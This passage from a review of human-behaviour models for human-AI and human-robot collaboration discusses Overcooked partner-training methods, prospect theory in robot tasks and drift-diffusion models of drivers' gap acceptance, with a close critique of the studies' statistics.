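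Their solution is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of to actions or paths:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × J(policy))

J(policy) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. A person is therefore likely to have a good policy but may have a mediocre one, and they keep whichever policy they have. Bayes' rule updates the probability of each policy after every action, as it does for goals in inverse planning. The prediction for the next action averages what all the policies would do, weighted by these probabilities.

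A simplified example with invented numbers omits the third route and has only two policies, habit A and habit B. A person with habit A takes route A on 95% of days, and a person with habit B takes route B on 95% of days. Because route B is faster, the exponential makes habit B nine times as likely as habit A at the start. The chance of route A on the first day is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14%. Each day on route A multiplies the odds of habit A by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19.

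| Days on route A so far | Chance of route A next, noisily rational | Chance of route A next, policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 66% |
| 2 | 14% | 93% |
| 4 | 14% | 95% |

The habit term in Ortega and Braun's formula could also produce 95%, but only if someone had measured the habit beforehand. Here the model infers the habit from the person's behaviour. Because it takes the reward as given, it cannot infer the reason for the habit. If a commuter chose route A because they liked its trees, the model would classify the choice as a mistake. Taking the reward as given is reasonable in a game with a published score.

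In a real task, the policies cannot fit in a list, because a policy gives a probability to every action in every state. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution in four steps:

1. A neural network takes the current state and a list of random numbers, and it outputs a probability for each action. Every list of numbers stands for one possible person. In Overcooked, the lists contain 1,000 numbers.
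2. Training adjusts the network to make [average of β × J(policy)] + [entropy of the policies] as large as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the policies are, so the network has to produce people who score well but differ from one another.
3. Nobody can calculate this entropy directly, so another network learns to tell the policies from a reference set that ignores the score. The easier it is to tell them apart, the larger the penalty on the first network.
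4. The researchers draw 50,000 policies, play out a game with each, and train a further network on these games to predict the next action from everything that came before.

The reference set also contains an assumption about how consistently people act. A parameter called α controls how much each policy's actions vary when the same state comes up again. Laidlaw and Dragan set α to 0.2, which makes each policy take nearly the same action each time. This value predicted real players better than a value of 1, which supports their view that people are consistent even when they are wrong.

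Actions in one state can also help to predict actions in another. In a small test world, a simulated person walks back and forth between an apple tree and a basket, going around an obstacle. A policy that starts around the right side and then turns back scores badly, so it gets little weight under the exponential. After the person goes right once, the model predicts that they will go right again on the next trip.

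### How well it predicts people

Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well the model predicted each player's next action from the game so far, using the 2019 recordings of real pairs in the kitchens Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. The noisily rational model did no better than random guessing in any of the three. The new model predicted almost as well as behaviour cloning, although it had not been trained on other people's games and had at most three minutes of play to adapt to each player.

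The comparison with random guessing makes the noisily rational model look worse than it is. People press keys much more slowly than the game runs, so most of the recorded actions were "stay", and a model that predicts "stay" nearly every time scores well. Laidlaw and Dragan found that even a version that did not use the game's score therefore appeared to rival behaviour cloning. When they left out the "stay" actions, that version did poorly and the noisily rational model improved. The Boltzmann policy distribution still beat both, though it predicted the right action slightly less often than behaviour cloning did. Its advantage is therefore real, but part of the noisily rational model's error in these kitchens came from failing to account for how slowly people act.

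The researchers tested collaboration with human proxies rather than people. Agents trained with partners drawn from the Boltzmann policy distribution did better with the proxies than agents trained with noisily rational partners. They performed nearly as well as agents trained with a cloned human model, except in some cases such as Forced Coordination.

They also gave some agents a memory of the partner's earlier actions, which should have let them adapt to that partner, but it made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may just be harder to train. Agents without memory cannot learn a partner's habits during a game, so the improvement in teamwork must have come from practising with many plausible partners. Learning from past actions made the predictions better, but it has not yet been shown to make an agent a better teammate.

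### Variety without a theory of error

If the benefit comes from practice with many partners, a researcher may not need a theory of how people go wrong. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this approach with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each one before training, halfway through and at the end. A new agent then learned to score well with all 96 saved versions. The separate runs settle on different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise, and the earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners.

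The unfinished versions turned out to be essential. These are the average numbers of soups per game, with an otherwise similar agent in each row:

| Practice partners | With a human proxy | With an untrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| All stages of training | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

The number of partners mattered less. With 4 training runs instead of 32, the agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, and with 128 it delivered 10.8.

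In one study, 114 people each played twenty one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned 10 cents per soup. They delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a cloned human model (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047). One player complained of partners who would "get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

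The human model in this comparison was weak. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, compared with about eight in the 2019 study, and trained the model on half of their data. They report that their cloned players scored higher than the earlier ones in three kitchens and lower in two. The study is strong evidence that varied artificial partners can beat a cloned model built from a few minutes of play, but it is not strong evidence that they would beat a good human model.

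Later researchers looked for better sources of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains each new partner to cooperate badly with the earlier ones, so that it has to find a different way of playing. It also adds a safeguard against partners that deliberately sabotage the game. In its study with 25 people, players averaged 3.25 points with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained this way did better (p = 0.045). With so few people, the result is promising but doesn't prove that the agent is better than an expert.

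*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), by Liang and colleagues, presents a method for generating partners whose styles fall between those of known partners. A network learns to describe each recorded partner's style by a short list of numbers, and new lists produce new partners. The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both, and a small amount of human data lets the method favour styles close to those of real players. Liang and colleagues tested their agents with real players, who played eight rounds and then rated their partners. The method improved scores whether the network had learned from artificial agents or from people.

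The artificial partners in fictitious co-play vary in skill and conventions, but they all learn to maximise the same score, so they do not cover every way in which people differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person trying to make tomato soup while a fictitious co-play agent spoils the plan. The paper instead gives the practice partners hidden preferences. For example, a partner may gain or lose 5 points for every onion it picks up, on top of the real score. Bias here means a difference in preferences, which the noisily rational model would handle by changing the reward.

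### Partners with human limits

Researchers can also give practice partners shortcomings that psychologists have documented in people. *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI ad hoc Teamwork*, presented at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, trains an Overcooked agent with a pool of partners that have human behavioural biases, and reports better results than with pools that lack them. The improvement may come from the biases being realistic, but it may also come from the extra variety, since fictitious co-play improved a great deal when its pool gained partners with no human traits.

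Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built in physical limits rather than biases in judgement. They used a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. The practice partners first learned to fly under these limits:

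- They saw the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and their key presses took another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, so the total delay was about 140 to 190 milliseconds.
- After starting an action they had to wait about 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another, and every press lasted at least 80.
- They noticed a change in speed only when it exceeded roughly 7% to 11%, and a change in tilt only when it exceeded roughly 4.5% to 8%, with adjustments for very small values.

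The delays varied from moment to moment and were occasionally long, as people's are. The researchers drew them from a distribution instead of modeling how evidence builds up, which is how diffusion models explain reaction times. Each partner still tried to get the best score it could within its limits, so this is an application of resource rationality.

As a check, 20 people new to the game each flew ten solo landings. The limited partners were 4.12 from the people on a combined measure of 22 features of play, where zero means identical, and the unlimited agents were 7.41 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited partners 1.62 times and the unlimited agents 6.12 times. The limited partners took 131 milliseconds to correct a tilt, compared with 286 for people, and spent less time idle, so limits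 on the eyes and hands evidently do not account for everything that slows a person down.

The researchers then trained main-engine agents with four kinds of partner and tested them in cross-play, which means with artificial partners that they had not met. The scores were as follows:

| Practice partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
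| Partners with human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | 250.8 |
| A population that trained together | 277.9 | 242.9 | 251.7 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | 244.4 |
| One partner that learned alongside the agent | 242.7 | 222.7 | 227.7 |

Only the agents trained with limited partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with their own kind, but limited partners were the hardest for every agent to work with, so any agent would tend to do better with other kinds. A fairer comparison between two agents uses only partners that neither agent's training method produced. In these comparisons, the agents trained with limited partners scored 4.5 points lower than the population-trained agents and 4.0 points higher than the fictitious co-play agents, and both differences could be due to chance.

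If people resemble the limited partners, the results with those partners matter most. With them, the agents trained with limited partners scored about 21 points more than the fictitious co-play agents but did not clearly outperform the population-trained ones. Simmons and colleagues had not yet run their study with human players. They planned to have 100 people play alone and with all four kinds of agent, partly to test whether cross-play ranks the agents correctly.

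### Why a proxy's score may not carry over

Researchers often test with programs instead of people because human studies are slow and expensive. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI models wrote programs to play a revised version of Overcooked, and each pairing of programs played 1,024 games. In the human study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people played six rounds each.

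Human proxies are usually trained on very little data, though they seem to offer both realism and quantity. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains its test proxies on five of the 2019 games per kitchen (three in Forced Coordination), which is at most about 15 minutes of play. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) cites these small datasets as one reason results are hard to compare. Behaviour cloning can do far better with large datasets, as it has in chess, but none that large exists for these kitchens.

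The proxies also cover only part of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared how cloned and real players divided the cooking and delivering, and found that the clones never used some of the human divisions. Carroll and colleagues had discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could alone, so their proxies imitate the more competent pairs, even though a new robot may well be paired with a beginner.

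Above all, a cloned player, or proxy, doesn't learn during a game. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same path, even when a person was standing in it. People worked this out and moved aside, but a proxy would keep getting in the way all game. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play agents did relatively better with people than with proxies. A test with proxies can therefore exaggerate how much a human model helps.

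An agent that has practised only with fixed partners may also be too quick to follow its partner. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, add practice partners that can switch between some conventions but not others, so the agent has to find out whether its partner will follow it to a better one. In a simulated meeting task where some meeting places were worth more than others, their agent scored 89% of the maximum with adaptable partners, while an agent trained only with fixed partners scored 79%. They did not test the agent with people.

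Tests with proxies have nevertheless ranked some methods correctly. In both the 2019 and the 2021 studies, agents trained with a human model outscored self-play agents when paired with proxies and then with people. In the 2021 study, agents trained by fictitious co-play outscored both of these types of agent. These differences were large, but those between recent methods are often small, and a proxy that misses some human strategies could easily reverse them.

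### Human limits or mere variety

Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only because its erratic play forced the agent to cope with more situations. They thought this unlikely because population training, which was supposed to have the same effect, had failed. But their population had only three members, and the success of fictitious co-play makes the explanation much more plausible. *OvercookedV2* (2025) is further evidence against a special role for human data. It found that separately trained agents could work together in the original kitchens once their training included more of the situations an unfamiliar partner might create. It concluded that those kitchens mainly test whether an agent has seen enough situations, and introduced new ones in which players have different information.

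Training agents with explicit models of human error has not yet been shown to produce better teammates than training them with a variety of partners. Agents trained with varied partners have succeeded with real players in several studies, while agents trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution or with partners that have human limits have so far been tested only with programs. A decisive experiment would train agents with two equally large and varied pools of partners, one with measured human limits and one with invented quirks, and have real people play with the resulting agents.

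The result might also depend on the game. Overcooked has a known score, no physical danger and little to gain from gambling, so loss aversion and distorted probabilities have few chances to affect play. The game is much better at revealing slow reactions, fixed habits and clashing conventions, and varied practice works well for those errors. A choice between a stable tower and a risky one would be a harder test for an agent without a theory of how people treat risk.

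Another limitation of training with varied partners, as in fictitious co-play, is that the agent learns what to do with many partners but does not produce a probability for what its current partner will do next. Game scores cannot reveal this limitation, but a robot arm that must keep clear of a person's hand needs that probability. The Boltzmann policy distribution can supply it.

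## Experiments with robots and human partners

Kwon and colleagues gave a real robot arm a human model that supplies such probabilities. This "risk-aware" model applies the noisily rational formula to prospect-theory scores. They compared it with the usual version, which uses average rewards.

### Stopping at a yellow light

In the first test, a survey, thirty people recruited online imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they stopped, they would be late and pay a fee. If they accelerated, they would be on time but get a 500-dollar ticket if the light turned red.

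The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Some questions gave no odds, some stated the percentage, and some described what had happened to earlier drivers, for example that 380 cars had accelerated and the light had turned red for 19 of them. People answered once with an 8-second limit and once without.

At a 5% chance of a ticket, the average ticket cost was 25 dollars, less than the late fee, so accelerating was the better choice, but most people stopped. Most also stopped at 95%, when stopping was the better choice. Kwon and colleagues report that when people had some information about the odds, between 55% and 80% stopped, depending on the condition. When one option was much better, 93% of answers were right, so people were not answering carelessly.

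Prospect theory can explain the caution at 5%. With the 1992 parameters, which overweight small chances, a 5% risk of the ticket feels as bad as a certain loss of about 41 dollars. The theory therefore predicts that a typical person will stop if the late fee is between 25 and 41 dollars, even though accelerating costs less on average.

The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the divergence between its predicted choices and the actual ones, so a more negative score is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The risk-aware model's whole advantage came from the questions with a 5% chance of red. The survey is less informative about time pressure, because everyone answered the timed questions first, which mixes the effect of the time limit with that of practice.

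Kwon and colleagues then invented groups of drivers who differed in how often they accelerated when facing a 95% chance of a red light. The noisily rational model could not fit the reckless groups, but the risk-aware model could. They count this as a strength, but it also means that almost no split between stopping and accelerating could have counted against the risk-aware model.

### Stacking cups with a robot arm

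In the cup task, the stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. The fast tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Fifty people first chose between the towers online, after watching five videos of each. All five stable towers and one of the five fast towers stood in the videos. Of the participants, 84% chose the stable tower.

The noisily rational model's best possible prediction for that result is 50/50, which would score about −1.4. The fitted model scored −1.3. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, which means its prediction was within about one percentage point of the true figure.

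Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the arm, using five cups on the table between them. The arm's software had data on where the cups were and how to stack them, but not on which ones the person would take. Each person built ten practice towers, five with each version of the robot, and then one more with each version for the comparison.

People built the stable tower in 75% of these trials. The noisily rational robot started towards the cup that the fast tower needed, so it often got in the way and had to replan. One person complained that it "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and rated the work as more efficient, and the arm travelled less far. They also tended to prefer the risk-aware robot as a partner, but that difference was not quite significant.

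Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter path as a sign of safety because the arm travels further when it has to replan around a person. This measure is indirect, and the result is borderline. With ten people, a paired two-sided test needs a t statistic of at least 2.26 to reach the 5% level. The statistic is 2.89 for completion time but 2.24 for path length, just below the threshold, although the paper reports the path-length result as significant.

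### Why people chose the stable tower

The laboratory trial is reasonable evidence that a robot works better when it predicts its partner correctly, but much weaker evidence for prospect theory. A robot that only counted which towers people had built before would also have predicted the stable one and kept out of the way just as well.

The accuracy scores are weak evidence, because the researchers fitted each model to the same choices they scored it on. The online result is a single percentage, while the risk-aware model has six parameters, including β. Three of them matter when there are no losses, and adjusting those three can match any split between two towers.

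The very small p-values for accuracy are also misleading. The online comparison involved 50 people, but its test has 29 degrees of freedom, which implies 30 observations. That matches the 30 sets of parameters the researchers drew when they fitted each model. Drawing more sets would make the p-value smaller even if the number of people stayed the same.

A more basic problem is that the two towers differ by only one point on average, so very small changes in the model reverse its prediction:

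| How the model scores the towers | Stable | Fast | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average points | 20 | 21 | Fast |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 14.0 | 15.7 | Fast |
| The same value curve, true probability | 14.0 | 12.0 | Stable |
| Points to the power of 0.95, true probability | 17.2 | 16.6 | Stable |

With its standard parameters, prospect theory predicts this choice incorrectly. It gives the 20% chance of success a weight of 26%, which more than offsets the reduced value it gives to large prizes. Kwon and colleagues' robot could predict the choice of the stable tower only because they had fitted the theory's parameters.

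The last row gives the simplest explanation. As with the certain 100 dollars, a slightly curved utility scale makes the noisily rational model rank the safe option first, so choosing it is not an error under that model. The experiment compared prospect theory with a model in which utility equals the points, which is much easier to outperform than one with a curved scale.

Another possible explanation is that people learned the odds from experience, which tends to make them underweight rare outcomes. With the 1992 value curve, the stable tower has the higher value once the weight of the 20% chance falls below about 23%, so a small change in that weight is enough. In the laboratory, someone who tried the fast tower five times during practice had a one in three chance of never seeing it stand. But such bad luck can't explain the online result, because everyone there saw exactly one success in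 five.

### A maze with several decisions

Kwon and colleagues say that their model's extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce, and that the robot has to know the rewards and odds the person faces. They also note that both tasks had a horizon of one. In an appendix, they describe a longer test with 17 people, which is in some ways the paper's best experiment.

Each player walked through a maze with visible rewards along the roads. The maze had two versions with the same walls but different rewards. Players knew they had a 95% chance of being in the first version and a 5% chance of being in the second. They had two minutes to reach one of two goals by a route of the minimum length. The researchers fitted both models to each player's moves in one maze and tested them on that player's moves in another. The risk-aware model predicted the new moves better (p < 0.05).

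At one fork in the test maze, players could take a certain 2 points or a 5% chance of 25. Of the 17 players, 12 chose the gamble, although it was worth only 1.25 points on average. At another fork, the safer road usually paid 0.9 points, or 1 point in an unlikely case. The riskier road usually paid 1.6 points but lost 8.4 in the unlikely case, for an average gain of 1.1. Fifteen players took the safer road, even though it paid less on average.

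These are the lottery-ticket and insurance patterns from the laboratory. If we treat each fork as a separate choice, the 1992 parameters predict the majority choice in both cases without fitting. Under these parameters, a 5% chance of 25 points is worth 2.2 and a certain 2 points is worth 1.8, while the safer road is worth 0.9 and the riskier one −0.4.

Standard prospect theory works in the maze, where people read the odds, but fails at the cup table, where they learned the odds by watching or building. The difference between described and experienced odds would produce that result, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so it could have another cause. Whatever the cause, the maze provides better evidence for the risk-aware model than the cups do, because in the maze the model was tested on choices that had not been used to fit it.

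### Bracing against a robot's push

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied ten people as they held the handle of a robot that moves across a tabletop. They tried to reach a target 25 centimetres ahead within half a second. On each attempt, the robot pushed the handle either towards the target or to the left.

A screen showed the probability of the sideways push, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The person had to decide before a countdown ended whether to relax or brace by pressing the handle to the right. Bracing took effort because the researchers set the sideways push to 80% of the force that each person could hold for three seconds.

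The model weighs that effort against the risk of failure. Success is worth 1 and failure −1, bracing subtracts an effort cost C, and a person who braces always succeeds. If w(P) is the weight that the person gives to a sideways push of probability P, then

advantage of bracing = 2 × w(P) − C

The person should brace when w(P), how likely the push feels to them, is more than half of C. If C is 1.3, for instance, they should brace when the push feels more than 65% likely. The noisily rational formula then converts the advantage of bracing into the probability that they brace.

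Five people traded effort against risk and braced more often as the push became more likely. Their fitted C values were between 1.1 and 1.6. The other five braced nearly all the time, whatever the screen showed, and their fitted C was 0.01, the lowest value the fitting allowed. One of them explained, "I trust myself more than the robot".

The split between the two groups matters more to a robot's designer than the exact parameters do. According to the fitted curves, when the chance of a push was 10%, people in the first group braced in about 7% of attempts and people in the second group in about 82%. A model of the average person would predict 44%, and none of the ten people was close to that. A robot could tell which kind of partner it had after a few attempts, which is much easier than estimating all the parameters of prospect theory.

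It is less clear whether people misjudged the probabilities. Lin and colleagues note that those who adjusted tended to brace in fewer than 10% of attempts when the push had a 10% chance, and most of them braced in more than 90% when it had a 90% chance. They read this as a distorted perception of probability, broadly in line with prospect theory. But someone who perceives the odds correctly and has a C of 1 should never brace at 10% and always brace at 90%, so the pattern could come from sensible choices. If it did reflect distorted perception, the distortion would be the opposite of the one in prospect theory, where people overweight small probabilities.

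Lin and colleagues also fitted a plain logistic curve, which makes no psychological assumptions, and it matched the choices about as well as the prospect theory model. For one participant, both models put the switch from relaxing to bracing at a probability of about 48%. The researchers do not claim that prospect theory is the best model, and they report that the fitted probability curves changed a lot when they started the fitting from different values. Some participants also said they had based their decisions on earlier attempts, which the model ignores.

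### Near-copies of the same movement

Prospect theory does not fix the noisily rational model's problem with nearly identical options. In the example of reaching around a bowl, adding a second leftward movement raised the predicted chance of going left.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that robots constantly run into a problem with the Boltzmann model of human choice, which counts similar options separately. The model was developed for choices between a few distinct options, but a hand can follow infinitely many paths that differ by a millimetre. Open space contains many similar paths and a narrow gap between two obstacles contains few, so the model predicts too much movement through open space.

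Their solution divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths, counting partial similarity:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × V(path)) / [sum of the path's similarity to every available path, including itself]

Similarity is highest for identical paths and falls towards zero as their features, such as distance from an obstacle, grow further apart. Suppose one path goes left around an obstacle and three go right, all equally good. If we set the similarity of identical paths to 1, the prediction depends on how similar the three are to one another:

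| Similarity among the three right-hand paths | Predicted chance of going left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |

The first row is the ordinary noisily rational model, and the last treats the three paths as one.

Bobu and colleagues tested this online with 80 people, leaving out three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left path and a right path across a grid, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. In that group, 41% went left, compared with the 23% predicted by the noisily rational model and the 47.5% predicted by the new model.

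With 37 people in the second group, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 57%. The old prediction falls just outside this interval, and the new one falls well inside it. The test was fairer than the one at the cup table, because the first group's choices fixed the prediction before the second group made theirs. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the other two.

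Similar paths also affect what a robot learns from a demonstration. When someone guides a robot's arm along a path with many near-copies, the ordinary model treats the choice as weak evidence about what they want, because many other paths would have been nearly as good. When the path has few near-copies, the model infers too much from it.

The researchers checked this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they tried to keep the mug away from a laptop. A computer cannot compare a demonstration with every possible path, so it uses a random sample of paths. With samples of 10 to 100 paths in the laptop task, the new model's conclusions varied less from sample to sample than the old one's. With 300 or more, there was no difference. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the new model was less consistent than the old one. Since nobody knew exactly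 what each person wanted, the trial could measure only consistency, not accuracy.

### Keeping a distance after a surprise

Every model described so far will sometimes be wrong about a partner, and a robot can prepare for that without knowing why. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) use β to measure how well the robot's model currently predicts the person. If the person does something the model rated as unlikely, the robot lowers its estimate of β. Its predictions then spread over more of the room, and it plans a route that stays further from the person.

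Suppose the robot considers only two values of β, 10 and 0.05 per metre, and initially treats them as equally probable. The person can walk straight towards a known goal or take a step that makes the trip 30 centimetres longer. The probability of that detour is about 5% if β is 10 and almost 50% if β is 0.05. One detour raises the probability of the low β from 50% to 91%, while one straight step lowers it only to 35%. It takes about four straight steps to cancel out one detour, so the robot becomes cautious faster than it becomes confident.

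The actual system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations. It rejects any route where the predicted collision probability exceeds 1% at any moment. Fisac and colleagues admit that checking each moment separately underestimates the risk over a whole flight, and they rely on constant replanning to compensate.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. They compared the adaptive β with a fixed low value and a fixed high one:

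| What the person did | Distance kept by the adaptive robot | Travel time of the adaptive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar to the others | Similar to the others |
| Walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about | Greater than both others | Shorter than both others |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar to the others | Several seconds shorter |

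The adaptive robot could be both safer and faster, which is encouraging. But the people in the recordings could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people never react to it. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration, without measurements to compare.

Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to speed up the calculations. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, drop the assumption that people ignore the robot. Their robot estimates from a person's movements whether that person is trying to avoid a collision and, if so, relies more on them to avoid it.

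An adaptive β is a good safeguard for a drone, which only needs to stay out of the way, but it would help the arm at the cup table less. If a partner kept building the stable tower against the model's prediction, β would fall towards zero. The arm would no longer be confident in wrong predictions, but it still could not work out which cup to fetch.

### Partners who affect each other

Wang, Shintre and colleagues (2022), in *Bounded Rational Game-theoretical Modeling of Human Joint Actions with Incomplete Information*, had 30 people push a virtual object in pairs, using devices that let them feel forces. They modelled each pair as players in a game and estimated the players' goals and degree of rationality from their movements. A model with boundedly rational players predicted the movements more accurately than one with perfectly rational players. Both partners were human, so the experiment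 supports this way of modelling joint movement but does not show that a robot using it would be a better partner.

A robot can also change how much risk a person takes. In *Risk-Taking Behavior in Human-Robot Teams* (Wille, Wiese and Pérez-Osorio, 2026), people played a balloon game with a small humanoid robot. Each pump raised the balloon's value but risked bursting it and losing the money. People took more risks with the robot than alone. Those who competed against it burst fewer balloons and scored higher, while those who worked with it took more risks without a similar gain.

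What a robot says may also affect how much risk people take. The University of Southampton's *The Robot made me do it* (2020) describes an experiment with 180 students, in which people took more risks in a balloon game when a robot encouraged them to. A designer who measures someone's attitude to risk while they work alone may therefore get the wrong parameters for the same person beside a robot. However, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence* (Frey, Pantoja and Lob, 2026) combined 220 studies of the balloon game with nearly 52,000 people and found that its quality as a psychological measure was limited overall.

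### What ten people and one decision can establish

A trial with ten people can detect a large difference between two robots if everyone works with both. Suppose the time saved by the better robot has a standard deviation of 5 seconds across people. If the true average saving is 5 seconds, the trial has about an 80% chance of producing a significant result. If it is 2.5 seconds, the chance is only about 30%. The average saving in the sample has to be at least roughly 3.6 seconds to be significant, so a trial that detects a true saving of 2.5 seconds will almost certainly exaggerate it. The shorter completion times at the cup table are probably real, but the difference will probably be smaller in the next trial.

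A study of ten people can also show that a type of partner exists, but not how common it is. Lin and colleagues found five constant bracers among ten participants, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 24% to 76%. A habit that one person in ten has will be missing from a sample of ten about 35% of the time. This is a serious gap for safety, because the robot may most need to predict the partner who occasionally lunges across the table.

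Even if a thousand people chose between 20 certain points and a 20% chance of 105, the result would be a single percentage that several explanations would fit. Varying the prize would distinguish them. People who value points to the power of 0.95 should switch to the fast tower once it pays more than about 109 points. People with the 1992 value curve and an accurate view of the odds should switch at about 125. People who build the stable tower out of habit might not switch even at 150. Researchers could fit each model at some prizes, test it at others, and compare it with a simple model that only counts past choices.

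Longer tasks also need more people, because people soon end up in different situations. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) analysed 720 online games in which 45 people walked across small grids to a workstation while a program fetched the right tool for them. The researchers estimated a separate rationality coefficient for each position from how often people moved optimally there. People nearly always moved optimally in about 60% of the positions that anyone visited.

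The players visited only 399 of the 870 positions. In about 40 of the visited positions, people hardly ever moved optimally, but most of these results come from one person passing through once. The method also gives a β of zero to a position where everyone makes the same wrong move, so it treats a systematic error as random choice. Even on grids of at most 60 squares, 720 games were too few to learn people's behaviour one position at a time. A robot in a larger workspace would therefore need far more data or a model that can predict what people do in unrecorded situations.

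## Large records of human decisions

A single experiment rarely yields more than a few thousand choices, while records of driving, online chess and pooled experiments can supply millions. With that many examples, a robot might learn to predict people without any theory of how they decide. Some of these decisions also involve real stakes or time pressure, which most laboratory choices lack.

### Going before an approaching car

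A driver turning left across oncoming traffic must judge whether the gap before the next car is long enough, a decision that researchers call gap acceptance. Studies of real traffic show that drivers accept more gaps when the oncoming car is further away in distance or time, but these studies rarely report how long drivers take to decide. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula measured both the decisions and the time they took in a driving simulator, where 16 people made 1,878 left turns. Each time the driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, at a speed that would bring it to the intersection in 4, 5 or 6 seconds.

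The drivers went first in 47% of the turns. When they had more time to cross, they went more often but also took longer to start. That is odd for a drift-diffusion model with fixed thresholds, because a longer gap is stronger evidence for going and should produce a quicker start. Zgonnikov and colleagues therefore let both the drift and the thresholds change as the car approaches:

drift = g × (T + q × D − C)

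threshold = a₀ / (1 + exp(−m × (T − T₀)))

T is the time until the car arrives and D is its distance. q is the weight given to distance, C is the point at which the evidence starts to favor not going, and g sets how strongly the evidence affects the decision. The threshold is close to a₀ when the car is many seconds away and falls to half of a₀ when T equals T₀.

Suppose q is 0.02 seconds per metre and C is 7 seconds. A car 120 metres and 5 seconds away scores 5 + 2.4, or 7.4, which favours going. Half a second later, while the driver is still deciding, the car is 108 metres and 4.5 seconds away and scores 6.66, which favours waiting.

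The threshold explains the slow starts. If m is 1 per second and T₀ is 4 seconds, the threshold is 0.88 × a₀ with 6 seconds left and 0.5 × a₀ with 4 seconds left, so a driver with more time gathers more evidence. In the basic drift-diffusion model, β is proportional to the threshold, which suggests that β can fall by about 40% during one approach.

The model reproduced the response times of all 16 drivers and the choices of most of them, and it predicted choices in conditions left out of the fitting. But it needed eight parameters per driver. Some drivers decided mainly by distance, while others hardly used it.

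Later studies differ on the thresholds. In *Are you sure?* (2024), drivers' response times also rose with distance, so the model's thresholds had to depend on both distance and time. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to traffic and found that fixed thresholds did about as well as shrinking ones in other studies of left turns and overtaking.

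Pedestrians make a similar decision, and the approaching car can influence it by slowing down or signalling. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, had 20 people in a virtual-reality headset press a button when they felt safe to cross. In their model, the evidence for crossing depends on the car's arrival time, its distance and how it is slowing down. For a second experiment, they added a display on the car announcing that it would stop, and re-estimated only two of the parameters from the first. According to Bontje and colleagues, the display worked as a fixed boost to the evidence. A robot arm that lights a lamp while waiting could model the lamp's effect on its partner in the same way.

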